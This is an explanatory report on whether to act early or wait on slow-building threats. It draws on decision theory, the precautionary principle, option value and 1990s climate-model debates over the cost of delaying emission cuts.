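# Acting early or waiting on slow-building catastrophes: the evidence from climate policy and other fields

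## What early preparation means and how its success can be judged

Some dangers build for years or decades before they do most of their damage, and governments have acted on them at very different stages. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, before most of the skin cancers that scientists expected could appear. By contrast, David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), counts more than 40 years of research and public debate, from the 1940s to the 1980s, before governments used what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer to protect people. By the 1990s, in his account, it was too late for precaution, and governments could only prevent harm that was already known.

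People in public health, environmental policy and disaster relief have long debated whether societies do better by acting early or by waiting until the damage is clear. People now debate the same question about artificial intelligence (AI), drawing on the same histories.

A *slow-building threat* is a danger whose causes accumulate over years or decades before most of its damage appears. The nearest official term, "slow-onset disaster", is narrower. *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), a glossary from the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR), defines it as one that "emerges gradually over time", and gives drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as examples. That definition concerns how the damage arrives, but a slow-building threat can also cause sudden damage after a long build-up, as when a neglected dam fails.

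Crisis researchers use a related term, the creeping crisis. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines it as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space, is foreshadowed by smaller events, draws varying attention, and is insufficiently addressed by authorities. The last condition makes the term awkward for studying whether early action works, because it excludes the successes, where officials dealt with a threat well and in good time.

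*Manifest harm* is damage that people have already observed and widely accept as caused by the threat. People may observe the damage decades before they accept its cause, as when doctors saw lung cancer deaths long before most governments accepted that smoking caused them. Famine relief has an official threshold for manifest harm. Under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the scale that United Nations agencies and large charities use, an area is in famine when, among other signs, more than 30 percent of its children are acutely malnourished and more than two people in every 10,000 die each day. Agencies that delay action until observed deaths allow them to declare a famine, as many did in Somalia in 2011, are waiting for manifest harm.

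*Lead time* is the interval between a usable warning and the point at which action can no longer prevent most of the damage. Much of the dispute between acting and waiting is about whether lead time runs out before or after the harm becomes apparent. With car exhaust, there was still time to act after the harm appeared. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, recounts how Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later, and the controls did catch up with the problem. The article counts this pattern as a success only where the environment can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change. Where the damage lags its cause by decades or cannot be undone, lead time may run out before anyone has visibly been harmed.

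### Three kinds of early action

*Early action* is anything people do before the harm is evident. It may prevent the threat, prepare a society to cope with it, or build the knowledge and institutions that make later action quicker. For example, testing, quarantine and vaccinating patients' contacts can stop an outbreak from becoming a pandemic. Spare hospital beds reduce deaths once a pandemic comes. A network of laboratories that tracks new viruses lets officials take both kinds of measures sooner.

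Disaster agencies draw the first of these lines too. A glossary from the ADRC, the Asian Disaster Reduction Center, separates measures to avoid harm, under the name of prevention, from measures to limit it, under the names of mitigation and preparedness. (Climate specialists use "mitigation" for cutting emissions, which is prevention in the sense used here.)

In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes the finding of Britain's COVID inquiry that the country's planning had concentrated on the impact of a disease and neglected preventing its spread. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic struck, told the inquiry much the same. Because Britain had prepared mainly for the impact, we can learn little from its experience about what a plan to stop the spread would have achieved.

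Evidence for one kind of early action is not evidence for another, because they work and fail in different ways. If giving farmers cash before a flood leaves them better fed afterwards, that is a reason to pay farmers before floods, but it doesn't show whether cutting emissions now is worth the cost. Cutting emissions requires many countries to cooperate, and the benefits come decades later to people who bore none of the expense, whereas a village can prepare for a drought on its own and keep most of the benefit. Research has to be judged differently again, because a programme that shows a suspected danger isn't real has succeeded even though it averted no harm.

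Staupe-Delgado (2019) writes in *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* that general plans meant for any hazard are best practice for sudden disasters but usually unsuitable for slow ones. He adds that slow disasters often fall outside the remit of emergency management agencies, and that early warning technology does not by itself ensure an early response.

### Four possible outcomes

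A warning may be right or wrong, and people may act on it or not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Early action taken | No early action taken |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat real** | Timely action: if the measures work, most of the harm never appears | **Missed warning** (false negative): the harm arrives and people had notice of it |
| **Threat unreal or greatly overstated** | **False alarm** (false positive): people pay for measures they did not need | Justified restraint: nothing happens and nobody has paid |

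The cells simplify real cases. Officials may act early on a real threat but choose a measure that fails or does more damage than the threat would have done. The relative harm of the two errors also varies from case to case, so one missed warning can do more harm than a hundred false alarms, or the reverse.

Many cases cannot be classified. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had put forward as false alarms, and for about a third of them found the science still too uncertain to tell. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed a measure against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 percent or more, that the risk was absent. A decision to study the danger further did not count as regulation. Their chapter and Gee's both appear in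 the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which describes false negatives simply as instances where early warnings existed and no preventive action followed, without requiring evidence that the action would have worked. A tally that compares missed warnings with false alarms on these terms therefore applies a stricter test to the false alarms.

The table also scores results, and a sensible decision can have a bad result. A government may be right not to spend heavily on a one-in-a-thousand danger, even if the danger then strikes. To allow for this in its first volume of case studies, published in 2001, the agency asked the authors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by modern hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That standard is fairer for blaming or praising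 officials, but the result still matters for learning which policies work.

### Why history is hard to learn from

To say that early action succeeded is to compare what happened with the *counterfactual*, what would have happened had people chosen differently, which nobody observes. The claim that officials would have averted a disaster by heeding experts' warnings also depends on a counterfactual, though this is easier to forget. Boin and colleagues recall that the American government did not treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis until 1985, and wonder how many lives earlier recognition could have saved. The answer depends on what testing, safer blood supplies and public advice could have done in years when doctors had no effective drug.

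Successful prevention adds a difficulty of its own, because it leaves no visible harm and so can look as if it was unnecessary. This is the *prevention paradox*; Tabarrok's name for it is the prophet's paradox. A critic of one of his papers had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration, since the disaster never came. One reason it never came, Tabarrok replies, is that governments restricted the chemicals. He expects the effect to feed back into politics, since leaders who earn no credit for emergencies that fail to happen have little reason to avoid them. (Epidemiologists use the same phrase for something else. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that a measure with large benefits for a population may offer little to each person who takes part, as *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*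 explains.)

The paradox is a weaker argument for early action than it first appears. No harm follows if a measure worked or if the threat was never real. These two cases can look identical from outside, so people can invoke the paradox to defend a useless precaution as readily as a vital one. Telling the cases apart takes other evidence, such as what happened in places that faced the same danger and did nothing, or a well-tested account of the mechanism.

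The choice of cases can also mislead, because people remember the warnings that came true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts issue 100 warnings, governments ignore them all, and 10 prove right. History books will describe the 10 disasters and the experts who were ignored, but people will forget the other 90 warnings. A reader of those books would conclude that ignored experts are always right.

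Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrated the problem with an example from economic development. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments kept tight control of labour, and inferred that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among the East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across a much wider sample of developing countries, including slow growers, it accounted for 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Governments of slow-growing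 countries had repressed labour just as often. Geddes showed that the famous cases could not support the theory, but she did not claim to have refuted it, since her test left out other influences on growth.

The best-known collection of ignored warnings has this weakness. Gee counts only five cases of precautionary action among the 34 in the agency's two volumes. The editors consulted an advisory board and scientific bodies when choosing topics, and they wanted to learn from expensive mistakes, so their choice is reasonable for that purpose. But a feature that recurs in the other 29 cases, such as an industry that disputes the science, may be just as common in cases where the science later cleared the product. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on bias in case studies, treats selection as a concern even for researchers, such as some historians, who do not want to generalise.

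### Acting before the evidence is in

The *Collingridge dilemma* is the standard statement of the trade-off between acting and waiting on new technologies. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to steer in its early stages, when too little is known about its harms to justify steering it, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes his example, the motor car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, other technologies had grown up around the car and would have had to change with it. *Lock-in* is the end state of such a process, in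 which early choices have become too costly to reverse.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to forecast better, and favored decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. One of his remedies, according to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), was to keep several technical options open, which is close to what economists call option value. Croy objects that flexibility costs money. A developer can't know how much of it to buy without some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, which is the foresight that Collingridge ruled out.

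The objection is sound, but some harms are easier to foresee than others, which suggests how to address it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new technology often does harm by old and well-understood means, such as a known pollutant from a new kind of engine, and that regulators have handled many such risks well. Regulators have had more difficulty, and the dilemma is most severe, when the mechanism of harm is new, when the risk depends on how people will respond to the invention, or when the technology is diffuse and loosely defined.

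The *precautionary principle* addresses the early half of the dilemma, when evidence is weak. Its most cited wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to put off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". States are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities".

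This wording requires less than admirers and critics often suppose. It rules out incomplete proof as an excuse for delay, but still allows the objections that a measure costs too much for what it achieves or that the damage would be minor and reversible. It does not settle how much evidence is enough to act on. Gee notes that treaties and laws differ on this, and on how far the principle binds public bodies. Hansen and Tickner summarise the case of critics, who fear that wide use of the principle would lead governments to regulate trivial or imaginary risks and lose the health and economic benefits of whatever they restrict.

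### What each kind of evidence can show

*Decision theory* can show under which assumptions about cost, probability and learning it is better to act before the facts are known, but not whether a given threat meets those assumptions.

*Climate models* come closest to showing what would have happened under a different choice, because a modeller can run the same simulated world twice and change only the year in which emissions start to fall. The result holds for the simulated world and depends on the modeller's assumptions about technology, politics and damage.

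Experiments give stronger evidence on narrower questions. In a *field trial*, researchers give early help to some randomly chosen households or villages and compare them with the rest. William & Mary's *Case Selection Module*, a university teaching text, explains that random assignment supports conclusions about cause within the study, while random selection of the participants supports extending those conclusions to others. Field trials can test whether early help reduces the harm from a shock, but they can't test global emissions cuts, because there is no second Earth for comparison. In *laboratory games*, researchers can vary the danger itself, its odds and its deadline, and watch whether groups pay to avert it. However, the players are usually volunteers, and they risk small sums for an hour or so.

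*Statistical comparisons* of countries or years solve Geddes's problem by including places where nothing went wrong. But the effect of early action is hard to separate from that of the wealth or competence that made it possible. Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even a data set of every existing country can mislead when the cause under study also affected which countries survived.

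Of these sources, only *case histories* can show who knew what, when they knew it, and why they waited or acted. They cannot show how likely the next warning is to be right unless there are also histories of warnings about disasters that never happened.

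## When acting now beats waiting in theory

In the 1970s, economists began to work out how much more care an irreversible choice deserves than a reversible one. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a stretch of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth if left undeveloped. They based their argument on the fact that society can still build on a preserved valley later but cannot turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

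Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a dam is worth 50 if a government builds it now and 45 if it builds a year later. The untouched valley will turn out to be worth either nothing or 90, with equal chances, and a survey will show which within the year. The valley is worth 45 on average, so building the dam now looks better if the government compares only averages. But if the government waits for the survey, it can keep the valley if the valley is worth 90 and otherwise build the dam for a value of 45, which averages 67.5. Without the survey, waiting would be worth only 45, whether the government then built the dam or kept the valley. The difference of 22.5 is *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

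Economists often call this amount quasi-option value, because investment theorists use "option value" for something slightly different. The investment version measures the net gain from waiting, which in the example is 67.5 minus the 50 from building at once, or 17.5 (Traeger, 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that option value of the Arrow and Fisher kind requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. In the example, the 22.5 disappears if no survey is coming.

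### Two irreversibilities

Arrow and Fisher's result favours protecting the valley because only the damage is irreversible. In other cases prevention can be irreversible too. A power company that fits scrubbers to its chimneys can't get the money back if the pollutant proves harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed the two kinds of irreversibility against each other. A society that expects to learn more may want to pollute less now to avoid damage it can't undo, or to invest less in pollution control to avoid buying equipment it may not need.

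Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models both a policy's sunk costs, which can't be recovered, and its "sunk benefits", the lasting damage it prevents. In his main numerical example, a government can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year by committing $2 billion. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, but that figure changes unpredictably, by about 20 percent a year. The pollutant decays at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the policy once annual damage passes $16 a ton. Allowing for the option to wait doubles the threshold to $32, which is above the current $20, so the government should wait. If the damage figure is twice as volatile, the threshold rises to nearly $60.

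Uncertainty favours delay in this model because adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while waiting another month adds only a month's emissions. This effect is weaker when the damage lasts longer. For a pollutant that never decays, the threshold in Pindyck's formula is about $21, barely above the current level of damage.

The model therefore gives some support to waiting, but its assumptions suit some threats better than others. It assumes that damage rises smoothly, with no point beyond which it jumps or becomes unstoppable. It also assumes that the policy's entire cost is sunk, which Pindyck himself says may be extreme. A government that repeals a tax or closes a research programme loses far less than the owner of a redundant power station. He also reports an earlier finding by Kolstad that, for a pollutant that never decays, faster learning means lower emissions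 now if prevention involves no sunk cost. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning could either raise or lower current emissions.

### Does the prospect of learning favour caution?

People who want to wait often say that science will soon know more, and people who want to act reply that ignorance is itself a reason for caution. In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a general condition for deciding between them. For a substance that may be toxic, it concerns how using one more unit today would change future welfare, assuming that people later respond as well as they can. That change depends on what people will then believe about the danger. Better research spreads out those future beliefs, towards near-certainty that the substance is either harmful or safe. If the curve relating the change in welfare to beliefs is concave (bends downwards), this spread lowers the average change and society should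 use less today, whereas if the curve is convex, society should use more.

The condition is hard to apply because the direction in which the curve bends is seldom obvious. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out the direction for substances that accumulate. They compared two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects to learn more about it. The society that expects to learn will make better choices later, so it can expect to be richer and has less reason to worry now. But its future is also less predictable, because its exposure will depend on what it learns, and a prudent society takes more care now when its future is uncertain.

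The precautionary effect is the larger one only if people are prudent enough. If v is the utility people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and absolute prudence, which measures the urge to save against future risk, is P = −v‴/v″. The prospect of better information justifies more caution today only if P is larger than 2A. In the most common utility function, with constant relative risk aversion γ, A equals γ/c and P equals (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and a value of around 30 is needed to explain the high returns on shares with the same function. Many of these estimates are above 1, which makes the prospect of learning a reason to use more of the suspect substance now.

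In some cases, irreversibility strengthens the case for acting now. Gollier and colleagues ran simulations in which society could not shrink the accumulated stock faster than it decays. With γ at 0.5, going from no information to fairly good information cut the best level of use today from 10 to 4 when the stock was reversible, and to less than 2 when it was not. With γ at 1, learning made no difference until the limit on shrinking the stock began to bind, after which it called for more caution. With γ at 2, learning and irreversibility had opposing effects, and the quality of the information determined which was larger. Many climate-economy models of the 1990s set γ at 1 and had no such limit, which Gollier and colleagues suggest may be why learning hardly mattered in those models.

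*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, is more favourable to caution. It finds that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. In the common utility function, that reluctance is equivalent to a high γ, so the argument fails under the same condition in both papers.

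These theorems concern how much the prospect of learning should change today's precautions, but not how large those precautions should be to begin with. A society with a high γ might rightly relax its controls slightly because better research is coming, and still have good reason to keep them strict because the expected damage is large.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers and no discounting, shows how strong that basic case for action can be. A threat is real with probability p. If it is real and nobody acts, it will cost 100. Acting now costs 10 and prevents the whole loss. Waiting reveals for certain whether the threat is real. If it is, late action costs 25 and prevents 60 percent of the loss, so the total cost is 25 plus the remaining 40, or 65.

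The expected cost is therefore 10 for acting now and 65p for waiting, so acting now is cheaper when p is above 10/65, or about 15 percent. The example includes both of Pindyck's irreversibilities, since acting now wastes 10 if the threat isn't real, and waiting costs 55 more than acting now if it is.

If a society acted on many separate threats, each with exactly the break-even probability, 11 out of 13 would be false alarms, but the society would do no worse than one that always waited. A long list of false alarms therefore does not prove that a policy of early action was foolish, unless it also includes the costs of acting needlessly and of failing to act when needed.

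The result depends heavily on how well late action works. If the threat has a 30 percent probability, waiting costs less only when late action prevents more than about 92 percent of the loss. The probability above which acting early is better ranges from 10 percent, if late action is impossible, to 40 percent, if late action prevents the whole loss. The result depends just as much on how well the early measure works. If it prevents only half of the loss and no further action is possible later, its expected cost is 10 + 50p, and it beats waiting only when the threat is at least 67 percent likely.

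A third choice is for society to spend 2 on preparation, such as training staff or drawing up plans, so that late action prevents 90 percent of the loss instead of 60. If the threat is real, society also pays 25 for late action and suffers a loss of 10. The expected cost is 2 + 35p.

| Probability that the threat is real | Act now | Wait | Prepare, then respond if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
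| 10% | 10 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| 30% | 10 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

Preparing costs less than either waiting or acting when the probability is between about 7 and 23 percent. It is also the safest choice for people who can't agree on the probability. Anywhere between 5 and 30 percent, preparing costs at most 2.5 more than the best choice, while waiting can cost 9.5 more and acting 6.75 more. This advantage depends on the assumption that a small sum spent early makes a late response much better, and for some threats no such preparation exists.

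### Why lead time runs out

Late action can prevent less of the loss when less lead time is left, and several mechanisms use up that time before the harm is visible.

Some harms come from exposure or pollution that builds up. Gollier and colleagues say that the risk of asbestosis, a lung disease, seems to depend on how long a person has been exposed. They also say that climate change depends on the amount of carbon dioxide already in the air, where it lasts about 120 years. Ending new emissions leaves that carbon dioxide in place, which people often misjudge even in simple experiments.

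Other threats grow exponentially. If cases of a disease double every three days, a one-week delay means about five times as many cases. A response that takes two weeks to organise must begin by the time the outbreak is about one twenty-fifth of the size that would overwhelm hospitals. The wards may look almost normal then.

The response may itself be slow. A parliament can vote money for nurses in an afternoon, but the nurses need years of training, and replacing a country's power stations takes decades. Climate modellers include this inertia when they estimate what delay costs. Lock-in, as with Collingridge's motor car, can also make late action more expensive, even when the danger has not grown.

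Finally, some work has to happen in order. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Ord was writing about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. If protection against one needs a long chain of discoveries, hiring ten times as many researchers at the end may not make up for a late start. This is the consideration Ord is least sure of, since the business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most.

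Ord gives further reasons to start early, which apply to some kinds of work more than others. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens, and training is useful in all the years that follow it. He thinks an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could yield a hundred hours of later work, while money invested at ordinary returns might buy twice as much work two or three decades later. But he adds that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

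### What people gain by waiting

Ord weighs all this against what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers were going to do the same work anyway. She was unlucky, but she had also relied on luck more than she needed to.

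Later workers may also have better tools. Ord thinks it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These are guesses, not estimates based on data. They support first building skills, money and influence that can be put to any use, then doing most of the specialised work when the threat is closer. He makes exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is credible or persuades other scientists to take it seriously.

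The right division depends on how far away the deadline is. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, and he advised giving more of the first decade to direction, training and growth. If the deadline had been ten years away, the same reasoning would have meant doing much of the specialised work sooner. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the mix of work people do.

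Waiting may also leave society richer, so that a given cost is easier to bear. Economists account for this partly through the discount rate, and the choice of rate can determine whether to act now or wait. In Pindyck's example, increasing the rate from 2 to 6 percent raises the level of damage that justifies action from about $14 a ton to about $57. This argument for waiting is weakest where the threat would destroy the wealth, or where the cost of a late remedy rises faster than incomes.

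### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), made the broadest case against trying to prevent harm in advance. He contrasted *anticipation*, in which a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, with *resilience*, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, gives his example from medicine, in which a ban on new drugs until their makers prove them safe is anticipation, and an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

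According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of Wildavsky's book, Wildavsky preferred acting ahead of a danger only where people can both predict it well and know what to do about it. If either condition is missing, he thought, prevention may do more harm than good. He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever materialise, and cannot tell in advance which ones are real. Each wrong guess uses up resources that society could have used to cope with the danger that did arrive. Prevention also harms people, because the same product often brings both safety and harm, and a rule that keeps it off the market removes the safety along with the harm. He wanted regulators to ask about "net benefit" and stop demanding "no harm".

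The worked example can illustrate much of this argument. Suppose there are 20 suspected threats, each with a 5 percent chance of being real. Acting against all of them costs 200, while waiting on all of them has an expected cost of 65. Now suppose one general preparation, such as a well-staffed health service, improves the late response to every threat. If the preparation costs 2, the total expected cost of waiting falls to 37. If it costs 20, the total is 55, which is still less than 65. General capacity can therefore be worth funding even when no single threat would justify it. Building that capacity counts as early action in this report, so Wildavsky is closer to the advocates of preparation than his attacks on anticipation suggest.

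He also held that richer societies are safer because they have more to draw on when something goes wrong. His evidence included the 1972 earthquake in Managua, Nicaragua, which killed far more people than one of similar size in Los Angeles the year before. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because wealth protects people from earthquakes partly by paying for stronger buildings, which have to be put up before an earthquake happens.

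Short accepts that people learn a great deal from trial and error but doubts that they can rely on it as much as Wildavsky suggests. Wildavsky counted total benefits and paid little attention to who suffers from other people's errors. He also assumed that companies' short-term interests will lead them to make safer products, an assumption that Short says empirical studies have not often supported. Short also argues that some of the safety gains Wildavsky credited to risk-taking came from scientific monitoring of public health, which governments had set up in advance.

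The more basic objection is that resilience works only if people can survive the first failure. Wildavsky's own theory depends on this, because he thought the parts of a system must take risks to keep the whole stable, which works only while failures stay within the parts. Short warns that accumulated damage to the biosphere may be nearing a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Wildavsky himself, in an earlier article with Sanford Weiner, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), described circumstances in which "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". The disagreement is largely about how many threats are like that and whether anyone can identify them in time.

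Slow-building threats weaken the case for trial and error, even when the failure is survivable. Trial and error works best when errors show up quickly, as when a drug makes patients ill within days. Asbestos workers often fell ill decades after they first breathed the dust, and by then builders had put asbestos into millions of homes.

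## What climate models say delay costs

In 1992 governments signed a United Nations treaty to stabilise greenhouse gases in the air at a level that would avoid dangerous interference with the climate. The treaty did not specify the level or how quickly emissions had to fall. Over the next few years economists and climate scientists used computer models to look for the cheapest timetable for cutting emissions, and disagreed about how much of the reduction could wait.

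The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published sample emissions paths to several limits on atmospheric carbon dioxide, from 350 to 750 parts per million (ppm). The level was about 280 ppm before industrialisation and 354 ppm in 1990. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, objected that nobody had checked whether economies could realistically follow these paths. They drew new paths that reach the same limits, but in which emissions rise for longer and then fall more steeply.

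They thought later cuts would be cheaper for several reasons. Power stations and buildings last for decades, and it costs less to replace them when they wear out than to scrap them early. Low-carbon technology was likely to improve. Money set aside for later cuts can also earn a return in the meantime. Richels, Edmonds, Wigley and Howard Gruenspecht give an example of this return in *Climate Change* (Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues, 1996), the record of a workshop in Austria. If removing a ton of carbon costs $100 whenever it happens, and investments earn 5 percent a year, then $31 invested in 1996 would pay for the removal in 2020.

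The fourth reason is that oceans and plants have longer to absorb carbon dioxide that people emit early. In the IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases*, a 1997 technical paper, the new path to 550 ppm allows 990 billion tons of carbon emissions between 1991 and 2100, compared with 870 billion on the older path. Lower emissions after 2100 must then make up for most of this difference, so the long-run total is nearly the same on both paths.

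*Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints* (Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong, 1998) reports that many people read the *Nature* article as advice to do nothing, despite its authors' warnings. The IPCC explains that even cutting emissions slowly at first requires companies to choose less carbon-intensive equipment whenever they build, governments to fund research long before the new technology is needed, and everyone to immediately adopt the measures that pay for themselves. Both sides therefore wanted early action, and disagreed mainly about how much to cut emissions early on alongside this preparation.

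### The cost of changing quickly

A reply came in *Nature* the following year. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, argued that earlier modellers had underestimated *inertia*, the slowness with which a system such as energy supply can change and the extra cost of forcing it to change faster. In their model, the cost of cutting emissions in any year is proportional to

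x² + D²A²

Here x is the share of business-as-usual emissions that is cut, and A is the increase in that share since the year before. D measures inertia in years. The first term is the cost of running an economy on less carbon, and the second is the cost of the transition.

With D at 50, raising the cut by one percentage point in a year adds as much to that year's cost as holding emissions 50 percent below business as usual, or 20 percent below with D at 20. In the formula, adjustment cost rises with the square of the speed at which the cut deepens. Ignoring technical progress and discounting, going from no cut to a 40 percent cut in 20 years therefore costs twice as much in adjustment as doing so over 40 years.

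A value of 20 years roughly reproduces the results of earlier models and suits cars, appliances, refineries and power stations, which last 10 to 40 years. Ha-Duong and his co-authors thought 50 years was more realistic for the whole system. New energy sources had historically taken about that long to grow from 1 percent to half of their eventual share, and buildings and road networks can influence emissions for even longer.

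They then calculated the cheapest path to each limit and how much more it would cost to begin in 2020 instead of 1997. The ranges below cover discount rates of 3 and 5 percent, and the cuts exclude measures that pay for themselves.

| Limit on carbon dioxide | Cheapest cut in 2020 | Added cost of starting in 2020, if D is 20 years | Added cost of starting in 2020, if D is 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
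| 450 ppm | 19–24% | 25–32% | 70–72% |
| 550 ppm | 3–7% | 2–3% | 8–10% |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, equally likely, unknown until 2020 | 9–14% | not given | not given |

The choice of limit matters so much because it determines how much time is left to act. Under business as usual, carbon dioxide in the air would pass 450 ppm around 2030 and 550 ppm around 2065. Waiting until 2020 would therefore use up most of the time available to stay below 450 ppm, but leave about 45 years for the 550 ppm limit. The IPCC reached a similar conclusion about a delay of a couple of decades. To stay below 450 ppm after such a delay, the world would have to return emissions to 1990 levels by about 2040, and might have to scrap much of what it had built while waiting.

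The last row of the table shows the effect of not knowing the limit. Although the three possible limits average 550 ppm, the cheapest cut is two to three times as large as when the limit is known to be 550 from the start. If the limit turns out to be 650, some of the early spending was unnecessary, but if it turns out to be 450, a society that had planned for 550 must change course very quickly, which costs far more. With high inertia and a 3 percent discount rate, the cheapest cut in 2020 rises to 21 percent if the limit is not known until 2035.

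In Pindyck's model, by contrast, uncertainty was a reason to wait because acting had sunk costs. Here waiting also creates sunk costs, in power stations and roads that society may later have to abandon.

These percentages come from the manuscript of the *Nature* article. Lecocq and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original, report different ones. In their account, the best cut rises from 2 to 14 percent when the limit is uncertain, and the cost of delay is 14 percent, or 35 percent if inertia doubles. The direction is the same in both versions, but the exact sizes deserve little weight.

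A more serious problem is that the model assumes the world must meet the limit at any cost, as the IPCC pointed out in *Progress since the Second Assessment Report on Decision Analytical Frameworks*, part of its 2001 assessment. A real government that learned in 2020 that 450 ppm was the right limit might find it too expensive and settle for 470. The model rules this out, so a one-in-three chance of a strict limit strongly influences the best policy today. If governments had more freedom to compromise later, the best early cut would probably be smaller.

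Not every modeller found delay expensive. Parry (1992) also included the cost of moving capital out of carbon-intensive industries. In his simulations, the emissions policies then proposed for the next 15 years made little difference to the cost of stabilising greenhouse gases quickly later. His result and the high figures for 450 ppm can both be right, because the cost of delay depends on how close concentrations are to the limit and how slowly the economy can change.

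A single value for inertia also hides large differences within the economy. In *When Should the Response Be Made*, another part of the 2001 assessment, the IPCC estimates that people can replace household and office equipment within a few years, but need up to 50 years to replace buildings and infrastructure and 100 to change the layout of cities. Lecocq and colleagues built a model with two sectors, a flexible one for industry and a rigid one for transport. After a 20-year delay, the extra cuts fell mainly on industry, because transport could not change in time. This suggests starting early with whatever lasts longest, even where a general delay would cost little.

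### Technology that improves with use

The IPCC set out arguments for both modest and stringent early cuts, and several of the same facts support both. Equipment wears out slowly, which is a reason not to scrap it and also a reason to make sure each replacement is clean. Workers need time to retrain, so modest early cuts spare some of them from unemployment now, while stringent early cuts avoid a more abrupt change later.

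Technical progress is the most important of these shared facts. Waiting saves money if clean technology gets cheaper by itself, but it also postpones the savings if the technology gets cheaper because people build and sell it. In Nakićenović and colleagues' volume, Michael Grubb contrasted a plan to "do R&D, then sprint" with a "steady walk" that uses the cheaper options as they appear. His evidence included wind power, whose cost fell by about two-thirds during the 1980s after California created a market for it.

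Engineers describe this process with a learning curve. If a is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units built so far, and b is how strongly cost falls with experience, the next unit costs a·x⁻ᵇ. Each doubling of x therefore multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. Grübler and Messner (1998), in *Technological change and the timing of mitigation measures*, give the example of Japanese solar cells, whose inflation-adjusted cost per watt fell from 16,300 yen in 1976 to 1,200 in 1985 and 640 in 1995. The cost fell by more than 30 percent with each doubling of installed capacity, which is high compared with most technologies.

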